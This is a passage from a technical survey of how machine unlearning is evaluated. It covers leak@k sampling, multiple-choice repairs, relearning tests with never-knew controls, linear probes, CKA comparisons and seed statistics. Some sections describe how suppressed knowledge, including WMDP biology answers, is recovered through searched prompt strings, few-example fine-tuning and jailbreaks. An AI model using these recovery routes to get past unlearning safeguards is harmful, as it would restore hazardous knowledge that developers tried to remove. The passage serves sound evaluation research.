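| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 1 | 1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. NPO's rise from 0.206 on a single answer to 0.745 on 128 overstates how much knowledge remains, because the reference, which was never trained on the answers, also rises to 0.622. A model given 128 attempts at an author's genre will often guess correctly by luck. NPO still leaks more than the reference, so some of the knowledge has survived. LoUK looks almost exactly right when judged on 128 answers,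 although it looks far too aggressive when judged on one.

RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. It repeatedly samples the model's answers and, when one leaks the knowledge, adds it to the forget set. They count its near-zero leakage as a success, and it has the best retain score in the comparison. But a model without the knowledge would have guessed the correct answer at least once on most of these questions. RULE's model either declines to answer or has learned to avoid the right answer, much like a model that scores far below chance on multiple choice.

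Averaging over samples would have hidden most of this. The NPO model answered 19% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its sampled answers were correct. When sampled, it answered correctly 10.7% of the time on the questions it had got wrong under greedy decoding, and only 62.4% of the time on those it had got right. These two shifts nearly cancel in the average (0.81 × 0.107 + 0.19 × 0.624 = 0.205).

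Reisizadeh and colleagues also applied leak@k to WMDP's biology questions. When they sampled repeatedly from an RMU model, the chance of getting the correct option at least once rose. That alone proves little, because a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of picking the correct one of four options at least once in ten tries. The written answers are better evidence, and the RMU model also leaked more in these with repeated sampling. In one case it chose a wrong option but named part of the right answer in its explanation.

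The NPO model stayed at 26% however many answers were sampled. When a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", was added, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Its written answers were gibberish, so damage explains that choice better than forgetting does.

### Repairing the multiple-choice test

Multiple choice is the practical option for comparing many settings of an edit. It needs only one calculation per question, gives the same result every time, and doesn't need a judge to interpret the answers. Judges of written answers can differ. Fan and colleagues' three automatic judges gave ELM scores of 38%, 40% and 31%. Written answers also take time to generate, and Reisizadeh and colleagues needed about an hour to produce 200 for each of 200 WMDP questions. A few additions to the multiple-choice test would remove its worst errors.

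**Shuffling the options** shows when a model has learned, or lost, only the link between a question and a letter, as Khan and colleagues found when they rotated the options. A strict version asks each question four times, with the correct option in each position, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always answers D scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores (¼)⁴, or 0.4%. But a model that consistently picks an option for its wording, without knowing the answer, will still get credit for a quarter of the questions, so a score of 25% doesn't demonstrate knowledge.

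**More alternatives** lower the floor and the noise. After the correction for guessing, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(m-1)}}$$

Going from four options to ten raises m − 1 from 3 to 9, which reduces the noise as much as tripling the number of questions. This works only if the new options are plausible to a novice.

**Answer probabilities** reveal both of the errors in the worked examples. The useful figures are the total probability of the four letters and the correct letter's share of that total. In the first example, the total is 0.0025, so the model has almost stopped giving letters. The correct letter's share is 40%, compared with 25% for a model with no preference, so the model still favours the right answer.

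**Written answers**, sampled several times, show what a user would get. Some of them are worth reading, as with ELM. They also need a comparison, and since WMDP has no reference model, a fair control could be a model given the same edit on an unrelated subject such as tax law.

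## Telling removal from concealment: relearning tests and internal probes

Even a good set of questions shows only how an edited model answers those questions. Relearning tests and probes of the model's activations are two other ways to check for knowledge that remains in the model but doesn't appear in its answers.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model answers a question again after further training on the answer, it may simply have learned the answer afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by testing facts that the further training left out. Their design has four steps:

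1. Collect facts so unrelated that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of separate historical events.
2. Split the facts at random into a training group, T, and a test group, V.
3. Run the unlearning edit on both groups.
4. Train the edited model on T only, then ask it about V.

T contains no clue to the answers in V. If the model answers the V questions correctly after training on T, the answers must already have been in its weights, so the edit had only concealed them. The edit concealed both groups in the same way, so training that undoes the concealment for T tends to undo it for V too.

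Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after the edit. The edit has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of 0 means that the edited weights would have followed the same distribution if the true answer had been 1949, so nobody could work out the answer from them. Researchers can't calculate I for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V after retraining as a substitute. High accuracy shows that the information is still there. Accuracy near chance suggests that it has gone, but a different kind of retraining might still bring it out.

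They tested a Llama model with eight billion weights on three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped. They edited the model with RMU, with GradDiff or by training it on wrong answers, and concentrated on edits that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. RMU and GradDiff lowered accuracy on the forget questions considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned close to its original level for every method on all three sets. Deeb and Roger express this as a recovery rate:

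$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the edited model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, though lucky guesses inflate it somewhat. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. A model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 25 / 60, or 42%. If the edited model recovers 88% of the original score, it scores 52.8%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives 27.8 / 35 = 0.79, so about four fifths of the knowledge came back.

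A fourth dataset gave a different result. It paired invented names with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model. After they corrected an error that gave some names two birthdays, retraining on T recovered nothing, so the edits seem to have removed these facts. This is only one dataset, but it supports the suspicion that invented facts, such as TOFU's, are easier to remove than facts learned in the original training.

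Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect facts they knew were hidden in the model. They trained birthdays into some layers and ran gradient ascent on others, leaving the layers holding the birthdays unchanged. Retraining on T then brought the V birthdays back.

### The same training for a model that never knew

The design fails if training on T helps with V, so Deeb and Roger require that it not raise accuracy on V in a model that never learned either group. They could check this for the invented birthdays, but they had to assume it for the other three sets because no Llama model is available that was trained without text about the twentieth century.

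Where a reference model exists, it provides the fair control for any relearning test. The original, edited and reference models all get the same further training, with the same examples and number of steps, and the capture fraction is calculated again from their new scores:

$$C_{\text{after}}=\frac{\text{original}'-\text{edited}'}{\text{original}'-\text{reference}'}$$

The dashes mark scores after the further training. Suppose that before this training the original model scores 80% and the edited and reference models both score 30%, so C = 1. Afterwards the original scores 82%, the edited model 70% and the reference 40%. The edited model gained 40 points, but the training itself can account for about 10 of them, because the reference also gained 10. C drops to (82 − 70) / (82 − 40) = 0.29. If the edited model had also reached only 40%, C would still be 1.

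Relearning speed needs the same comparison. Kodama and colleagues included such a control for their two-layer networks, but EMBER's relearning test had none.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran the control on networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They removed one class with several published edits and trained ten other networks from scratch without it. They then trained networks on five photographs of the missing class and counted how many passes through those photographs a network needed before it recognised 90% of new photographs of that class.

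| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than any of the retrained networks and kept more of their other abilities, which is good evidence that both had retained something useful about the class.

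SCRUB's result may not be a recovery, although it looks like the largest one. A network that gave every photograph the missing class's label would correctly label all the photographs in that class and no others, which fits the 0% in the last column.

The Amnesiac networks had the opposite problem. None of the three learned the class, although most of the retrained networks, which had never seen it, did. If each run had a 30% chance of failing, as the retrained networks suggest, all three would fail about 3% of the time. The edit may therefore have made the class harder to learn than it is for a network that has never seen it, but that doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

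### When the test supplies the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that some tests put knowledge into a model and then count it as recovered. One of its experiments uses a control model, Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so can't have been trained on facts about TOFU's invented authors. The researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions, and tested it on other questions.

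Accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly, even though they were supposed to be about different people. The model may have picked up the question writer's habits, or just learned to answer with a letter. An edited model could improve for the same reasons, and an evaluator who didn't run the control might mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

The same paper criticises tests that add text to the prompt. In these tests, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an edited model more likely to answer correctly. One such string brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. The paper compares the information needed to specify that many answers with the amount the string could hold:

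$$1300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1430\text{ bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad100\times\log_2 32000\approx1500\text{ bits}$$

Here 1,300 is roughly the number of questions, 4 the number of options and 32,000 the size of the model's vocabulary. The string is therefore long enough to encode the answers, but it doesn't necessarily do so. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to most of the answers.

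A further experiment also supports the objection. The researchers trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used the copy to find a string. When they put this string before questions to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had edited the original model, so the gain could not have come from knowledge that an edit had concealed.

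The paper concludes that the string can supply knowledge, but the string may also have helped the model use what it already knew or choose letters better. A string found with a copy that hadn't seen the answers would be a fair control. One result gives some reason to suspect an effect on letter choice. With a string of this kind, an edited model scored 53.9% when the program compared letters but only 26.3% when the model had to write its answers.

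The objection is much weaker against some other results. The paper cites Łucki and colleagues, who found that an RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples from outside the forget set. The original model scored 64.4%. With the chance floor as the reference score, C falls from 0.88 to 0.05. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, and learning the question format would barely help a model that had to guess.

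The paper proposes two principles, that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and that it should reflect how people will use the model. In practice, evaluators would state how much information a test could have supplied and report results for several answer formats. They would also count it as proof of failure if the model can still reproduce a forget text from a very short prompt, but would not take the absence of such a text as proof of success. The never-knew control helps with the first principle because it measures how much the test taught the model.

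The experiments covered only a few unlearning methods and academic datasets, so they show that these errors can occur, not that most relearning results are wrong.

### Recovery through shared sentence form

The BLUR benchmark paper reported that retraining brings back more forgotten material when the retraining text is closer in topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the texts in that comparison differed in length, so some models got more training steps than others. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of a related topic disappeared. For the Harry Potter edit, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much forgotten material as descriptions of Potter did.

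They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic, and tested this on TOFU. After editing a model to forget ten invented authors, they asked for the full name of, for example, an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. They compared two retraining sets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- **Same form:** requests for the full names of different authors, identified by birthplace and date.

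They measured the similarity of two sentences as

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{single-character changes needed to turn one into the other}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

The same-form set was more similar to the target questions on average (0.45) than the same-topic set (0.23). Retraining on it also restored more of the forgotten names after each of the three edits tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the same-form set restored names within a few steps of retraining, while the same-topic set restored none.

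This is strong evidence of concealment, because the same-form set never mentions the forgotten names, and an answer counted only if it contained the author's exact full name, which a model could hardly guess. The same-topic questions contain the names but brought back less than the same-form set did.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by comparing the loss on two parts of each answer. The edits raised the loss on the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than on the name itself. Retraining on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the model can then produce the forgotten name after it.

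They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many different forms before the edit. After 50 steps of this edit, retraining on the same-form set no longer brought back any names. The edit also did less damage, with an average score on the retained authors of 0.31 instead of 0.16. But rewriting the forget questions lowered their similarity to the retraining set from 0.45 to 0.22, so a harder test would retrain on questions about other authors in the same variety of forms.

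Given these results, training on T may restore V in Deeb and Roger's test partly because both sets of questions are multiple-choice. Their conclusion still holds, because T doesn't contain V's answers. But if retraining on differently worded text doesn't restore the knowledge, that is only weak evidence that it was removed.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, classify edits by two drops in score. Let E₀ be the original model's score on a set of questions, E_u its score after unlearning and E_r its score after relearning. Then

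$$\Delta_u=E_0-E_u\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_r=E_0-E_r$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δ_u is large on both the forget and the retain questions. It is reversible if Δ_r on the forget questions is close to zero, meaning that relearning restores the original score. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights that scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. A single unlearning request usually caused mild, reversible forgetting. With gradient ascent and a penalty for changing the output on retain text, forget accuracy fell to 71.0%, and relearning restored it to about 77%. They also sent the model long series of requests, with these results:

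| Edit | Relearning text | Forget accuracy, after edit and after relearning | Retain accuracy, after edit and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, small steps | Forget set | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, steps ten times as large | Forget set | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| GradDiff on weights chosen by WAGLE, 50 requests | Half of the retain set | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
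| The same method with larger steps, 50 requests | Unrelated text | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

The model in the first row seemed ruined but recovered completely, so a collapsed score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The recovery in forget accuracy isn't decisive, because the model was retrained on the forget set itself. A final score above the original also suggests that the model learned something from that text, though Xu and colleagues suggest instead that unlearning followed by relearning strengthens useful features. Retain accuracy is better evidence, because it rose by 51 points without any retain text in the training. Much of the ability behind it must therefore have survived the edit.

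The model in the second row didn't recover even when given the forget set, because the edit had destroyed its general abilities.

Xu and colleagues call the last two cases "seemingly irreversible" and non-catastrophic. The word "seemingly" is necessary because these models were retrained on the retain set or unrelated text, while the earlier ones were retrained on the forget set. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and the table doesn't show whether it would have restored these models too. The retain score also fell by 10 to 14 points, which is hard to describe as close to zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise thresholds between the categories.

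They describe NPO after six requests as reversible, but its forget accuracy barely changed with relearning (71.6% before, 71.2% after), so it doesn't fit that category.

They also looked for a way to predict recovery without relearning. At each layer, they measured how far the edit had moved the average activation along the two main directions of variation in the original model, then averaged these distances across layers. Under gradient ascent with 100 requests, the average distance was about 10 to 12 in the models that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't. The model that didn't recover was also trained with by far the largest steps, so the distance may mainly reflect the size of the edit. In the WAGLE experiments, a model with a distance of about 12 recovered poorly, although the relearning text was different.

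### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations still distinguish the forgotten material. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations for labelled examples, and trains a simple classifier on them. If h(x) is the vector of activations for example x, the probe picks the class k with the highest score

$$w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k$$

and training adjusts only w and b.

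In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied probes to image classifiers after six kinds of edit. They conclude that the edits mostly change the output layer and leave the forgotten classes easy to separate in the layer below. But a probe is trained on labelled photographs of the forgotten class, so it may learn to recognise the class from those photographs. Features that help a network distinguish birds from trucks may also help a probe pick out aeroplanes, even if the network was never trained on aeroplanes.

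Gao and colleagues include a network retrained without the class, which measures this effect. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes, with C calculated from the probe results. One experiment removed one of ten classes, and the other removed 20 of 200.

| Network | One class, answers | One class, probe | C | 20 classes, answers | 20 classes, probe | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0 | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0 |
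| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.09 | 3.4% | 56.5% | 0.27 |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.09 | 1.0% | 57.8% | 0.23 |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 0.52 | 9.7% | 61.1% | 0.14 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 1.15 | 5.5% | 56.9% | 0.26 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 1.62 | 0.0% | 54.7% | 0.32 |
| SVD | 0.0% | 61.8% | 1.93 | 59.0% | 63.6% | 0.07 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 1 | 0.0% | 30.4% | 1 |

A probe can score high on a network that has no stored knowledge of the class, as the retrained network's 77.4% shows. SalUn and random labels score 15 points higher than that, so they left traces of the class. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD score below the retrained network, so "illusion" is a poor description of their results in the first experiment.

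The evidence against the edits is much stronger with 20 classes. After all six edits, the probe's accuracy was at least 24 points higher than on the retrained network, although most of the edits had reduced the network's own accuracy to a few per cent. In a third experiment, which removed one of 100 classes, the probe did better on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%), so C has no sensible meaning there.

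Gao and colleagues explain how an edit can suppress a class without removing its features. In a well-trained classifier, the features of photographs from class k cluster around an average μ_k, and the output layer's weight vector w_k points in the same direction. They show that if the features stay fixed, gradient ascent under idealised conditions turns the vector round, so that

$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

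The vector for the forgotten class then points directly away from that class's features, so the network almost always predicts another label even though the features are unchanged.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that an edit can pass the usual test by changing only the output layer. When they restricted SalUn to that layer, accuracy on the forgotten class in the ten-class experiment fell to zero and accuracy on the others stayed at 93.4%. The edit didn't touch the lower layers, so it couldn't have removed any knowledge from them.

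Their remedy ties each output vector to the average features of its class, so an edit has to change the features as well. Combined with UNSIR, it lowered the ten-class probe score to 31.2%. That score corresponds to a C of 3.8, a large overshoot, though Gao and colleagues count results below the retrained network's as an advantage. Combined with random labels, the remedy left the network recognising 80.7% of the photographs it was supposed to forget.

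Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models have low accuracy, yet jailbreaks can still elicit the answers. A probe measures only the activations that a particular input produces, while the knowledge may be stored in weights that this input doesn't activate. Hong and colleagues examined the weights directly to check whether edits had changed the concept vectors.

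### Comparing activations with several retrained networks

Another approach compares the edited network's activations with those of a retrained one. The difficulty is that two networks can represent photographs in equivalent ways but with their features in a different order or rotated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing the relations between examples. Let each row of X hold one network's activations for a photograph, and each row of Y the other network's activations for the same photograph. After centring,

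$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert}$$

The matrix XXᵀ lists how similar the first network's features are for each pair of photographs. If R rotates the features, then (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the similarities don't change. A CKA of 1 means that both networks' features have the same pattern of similarities.

Yong and colleagues compared each edited network with their ten retrained ones, which show how much networks differ when only the random seed changes. They also retrained an eleventh as a check.

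| Network | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| Eleventh retrained network | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |

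All four edits look successful when judged by accuracy, but SCRUB and Amnesiac lowered the network's CKA similarity to a retrained one, and SSD and POUR-D closed only a small part of the gap. Differences between seeds don't explain these results, because pairs of retrained networks had CKA values between about 0.78 and 0.84 for the forgotten class.

Yong and colleagues compared the direction of the average change in activations caused by each edit with that caused by retraining. SCRUB and SSD shifted activations on the forgotten class in nearly the same direction as retraining, with cosines of 0.93 and 0.88, but shifted them partly in the opposite direction on the other classes, with cosines of −0.28 and −0.34. For several edits, much of the remaining mismatch on the forgotten class lay along the direction of retraining instead of being spread evenly across directions.

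The high cosines are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because both changes start from the same network. If the average activations of the original, edited and retrained networks were three vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between the two changes would still be 0.5. Some difference between the forgotten class and the others is also normal, since the eleventh retrained network had cosines of 0.96 on the forgotten class and 0.54 on the others. The negative values for SCRUB and SSD are therefore more convincing evidence that these edits differ from retraining.

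A mismatch in activations doesn't measure how much knowledge remains. Amnesiac was by far the least similar to the retrained networks on the forgotten class, but it never relearned the class from five photographs. POUR-D was the most similar of the four, yet in two of its three runs it relearned the class about three times as fast as the retrained networks. CKA shows whether an edit reproduced the effect of retraining, but a relearning test with a never-knew control is still needed to check whether leftover knowledge speeds up relearning.

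## When few edits are compared: a study with three seeds

POUR-D relearned its missing class quickly in two of three runs, and many other comparisons of edits use equally few runs. With so few, chance or selective reporting can determine which edit looks better. Wu and colleagues also used only three seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in each run), but they decided beforehand what would count as success.

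### One method in three roles

Wu and colleagues tested Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL), which other researchers had developed to improve ordinary training through tiny changes to photographs and labels. For unlearning, DPL estimates the direction v in which deleting the forget set would move a network's weights. It then changes each photograph x, with label y, so that training on it moves the weights that way:

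$$\delta_x=-\nabla_x\,\langle\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x,y),\,v\rangle$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so a large inner product means a training step on x would move them away from v. With the minus sign, the pixel changes turn the step towards v.

This might help unlearning in three ways. According to Wu and colleagues, people had used evidence for the more modest claims to support the claim that DPL causes forgetting. They therefore gave each claim its own control and pass mark:

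- **Causing forgetting.** The control is the same short round of training on unchanged photographs. To pass, DPL had to keep accuracy at 99% on retained photographs and 93.5% on new ones, and end up closer to a retrained network than an existing edit called AMUN.
- **Protecting accuracy.** Another objective does the forgetting, while DPL changes the retained photographs used alongside it. The control uses them unchanged. DPL had to forget equally well (within 0.25 percentage points), lose no accuracy, gain some on retained or new photographs, and resemble the retrained network at least as closely under a membership inference attack.
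- **Speeding up AMUN.** AMUN trains the network on slightly altered forget photographs with wrong labels, and spends many steps finding the alterations. DPL supplies a starting point for this search. The controls are AMUN's usual starting point and a cheap one based on a single gradient. DPL had to beat both, with its own computing time included.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. For each seed, Wu and colleagues trained a network, deleted 5,000 of the 50,000 training photographs at random, and retrained a reference network without them. Because the deletion was random, the reference network still classified about 95% of the deleted photographs correctly.

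### Errors found before the comparison

Before comparing anything, Wu and colleagues checked the code and found that it didn't apply the changes DPL is supposed to make. It calculated the pixel changes on photographs that it had randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled, then added those changes to the originals. If it had flipped a photograph, for example, it added a change meant for the left edge to the right edge. They corrected this.

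The changes to the labels were so small that rounding erased them. An experiment that seemed to test changed labels had therefore tested only the extra training. Wu and colleagues left label changes out of the later experiments.

A check on a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, revealed another error. The network had learned from rescaled photographs, but the published evaluation code fed it unscaled ones, which cut its accuracy from 57.6% to 12.3%. Correcting the input during AMUN's edit raised the edited network's accuracy on new photographs from 26.6% to 55.6%, a larger change than switching methods produced. Both edited networks in the forgetting comparison on this dataset scored below 12% on new photographs, so Wu and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

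### Results for each role

For the forgetting claim, Wu and colleagues tried both signs of the change, two ways of scaling it and four strengths on seed 1. They then picked the version closest to the retrained network:

| Network | Deleted photographs | Retained photographs | New photographs | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.6% | 100.0% | 94.4% | 12.4 | 0 |
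| SalUn | 99.0% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| AMUN | 99.7% | 99.8% | 93.5% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| DPL | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The last column averages the four differences from the retrained network. DPL's network was accurate, but it still recognised every deleted photograph. Stronger changes affected the deleted photographs more, but they also reduced accuracy on new ones much more.

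Wu and colleagues then froze the settings for all three roles and ran them on three seeds. Here a negative number means that DPL had a smaller average gap than its control:

| Role | Control | Seed 1 | Seed 10 | Seed 100 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing forgetting | Unchanged photographs | +0.063 | +0.033 | −0.011 | 0 of 3 |
| Protecting accuracy | Ordinary retain training | −0.023 | −0.044 | +0.168 | 1 of 3 |
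| Speeding up AMUN | Usual starting point | +0.195 | +0.036 | −0.310 | 0 of 3 |
| Speeding up AMUN | Single-gradient starting point | −0.052 | −0.071 | +0.153 | 0 of 3 |

Judged as a way of protecting accuracy, DPL passed only on seed 10. On seed 1 it failed because its accuracy on the retained photographs was 0.0178 points lower than the control's, a difference of eight photographs out of 45,000. On seed 100 it raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on both retained and new photographs, but its membership score was 2.1 points further from the retrained network's. The pass mark has no tolerance for small differences, so these failures are poor evidence that DPL does harm, though they do count against the claim that it reliably helps.

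The speed test shows why the control matters. On seed 1, AMUN's full search took 415 seconds, and a one-step search starting from DPL took 248, an apparent saving of 40%. But a one-step search from AMUN's usual starting point took 184 seconds. The saving came from taking fewer steps, and the DPL calculation added 66 seconds. In the final comparison, with three steps for every method, DPL took 30–36% longer than the faster control. Even ignoring time, DPL did not beat both controls on any seed, as its average gap was always between theirs.

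These results apply to DPL as released. Its program for estimating v stopped long before the estimate stabilized, and running it four times as long gave pixel changes with a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to the ones tested. DPL might work better with a more accurate estimate.

### What three paired seeds can show

The comparisons are paired by seed. DPL and its control use the same network and forget set, so a network that is unusually hard to edit affects both. If the two were equally good, DPL would have an even chance of winning on each seed and would win on all three with probability (½)³ = 1/8. The chance that either of them wins on all three is 1/4. Winning on all three seeds is therefore weak evidence that DPL is better. With five seeds, the chance that DPL wins on all of them by luck would be 1/32.

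A method that passes on half of all seeds has a 1/8 chance of failing on all three seeds tested, so zero passes out of three doesn't prove that a method never works.

The size of the differences gives more information than the number of wins. If the differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval from three seeds is

$$\text{average}\pm4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt3}\approx\text{average}\pm2.5\,s$$

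The interval for causing forgetting runs from 0.06 better than the control to 0.12 worse. On seed 1, DPL would have needed a further improvement of 0.43 to match AMUN, so three seeds are enough to reject it as a way to cause forgetting. The interval for protecting accuracy runs from 0.26 better to 0.32 worse, which is wider than any observed difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds are too few to distinguish a small real benefit to accuracy from noise.

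Changing the seed also changed both the trained network and the forget set, so we can't tell which change reversed the outcome on seed 100. Wu and colleagues had chosen the settings using seed 1, so that seed was not a fresh test.

### The best of several candidates

Choosing settings on the test data makes a method look better than it is. Suppose five edits all have a true capture fraction of 0.60, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the five measurements will average about 0.66.

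With two candidates, the size of this error is easy to calculate. The larger of two numbers a and b is their average plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

If both are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first term averages 0. The difference a − b has standard deviation √2, so its absolute value averages 2/√π, and the second term averages 1/√π ≈ 0.56. For more candidates, a computer can calculate the expected maximum:

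| Equally good candidates | Average advantage of the best one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

A researcher who tries ten layers and reports the one with the highest test score makes the same error as one who reports the best of ten methods. Four layers, five learning rates and three stopping points give 60 combinations to choose from, and if all were equally good, the best would still score about 2.3 standard deviations above average by chance. The error is usually smaller than this because neighbouring settings give similar results, but it isn't zero.

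Selection matters even more when the control's result is chosen from fewer versions. If a researcher reports the best of ten versions of an edit but runs the control only once, the edit will appear to exceed the control by about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.08 in the example above, even if there is no real difference between them.

In Wu and colleagues' forgetting test, this error favoured DPL. DPL failed even with its best version on seed 1, so the selection doesn't undermine the negative result. If DPL had passed narrowly, that result would have needed confirmation on new seeds.

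Choosing settings on the forget set is reasonable for a developer who wants one good edit of one forget set. Dorna and colleagues defend it for TOFU and MUSE because unlearning there is meant to erase a known forget set. They tried 20 settings for GradDiff, combining five learning rates with four weights for the retain loss. But the winning score is still somewhat inflated, and it doesn't show that the same settings would work on another forget set.

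### Ranking an edit among random controls

To test whether the choice of weights matters, a researcher can compare an edit with m controls that change random weights. If b of the controls do at least as well as the edit, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves a formula of this form for tests that shuffle data at random. If the chosen edit is no different from the random ones, all m + 1 edits are equally likely to rank first, so the chosen edit ranks first by luck with probability 1/(m + 1). The p-value can't be smaller than that.

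If b of the m controls do at least as well as the edit, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With four controls, even an edit that beats them all has p = 0.20, and it takes at least nineteen controls to reach 0.05. With only the three random draws of value vectors that Lee and colleagues used, p could not be lower than 0.25. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many programs calculate b/m instead, which makes the p-value too small by about 1/m. An edit that beats all four controls would then have p = 0 instead of 0.20.

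Choosing the best of several edits also makes this test unreliable. If a researcher tries five edits that are no better than random controls and compares the best one with nineteen controls, it will rank first with probability 5/24, or about 0.21, but the formula would give 0.05.

A researcher who can't run nineteen controls can repeat the comparison on another concept. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of beating all four controls on each of two concepts by chance is 1/25 = 0.04. Alternatively, the researcher can assume that the controls' scores follow a bell curve and use their spread. With four controls, the edit then has to beat their average by about 2.6 of their standard deviations to reach 0.05. The assumption is hard to check with four values.

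### Seeds, questions and concepts

A larger experiment helps only if it repeats the part that varies. Several things can vary:

| Source of variation | What to repeat | Claim that the repetition supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Train a new model, then edit it | The edit works on other models trained the same way |
| The edit | Edit the same model with a new seed | The result wasn't a lucky run |
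| Forget examples | Draw another forget set for the same target | The result doesn't depend on those examples |
| Questions | Ask more questions about the target | The score is accurate for this concept |
| Concepts | Remove other concepts | The method works on other concepts |

Researchers often repeat the edit but not the original training. To compare these two sources, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers per dataset and ran each edit on them with ten seeds. For I trained models with J edits each, the variance of the average score is

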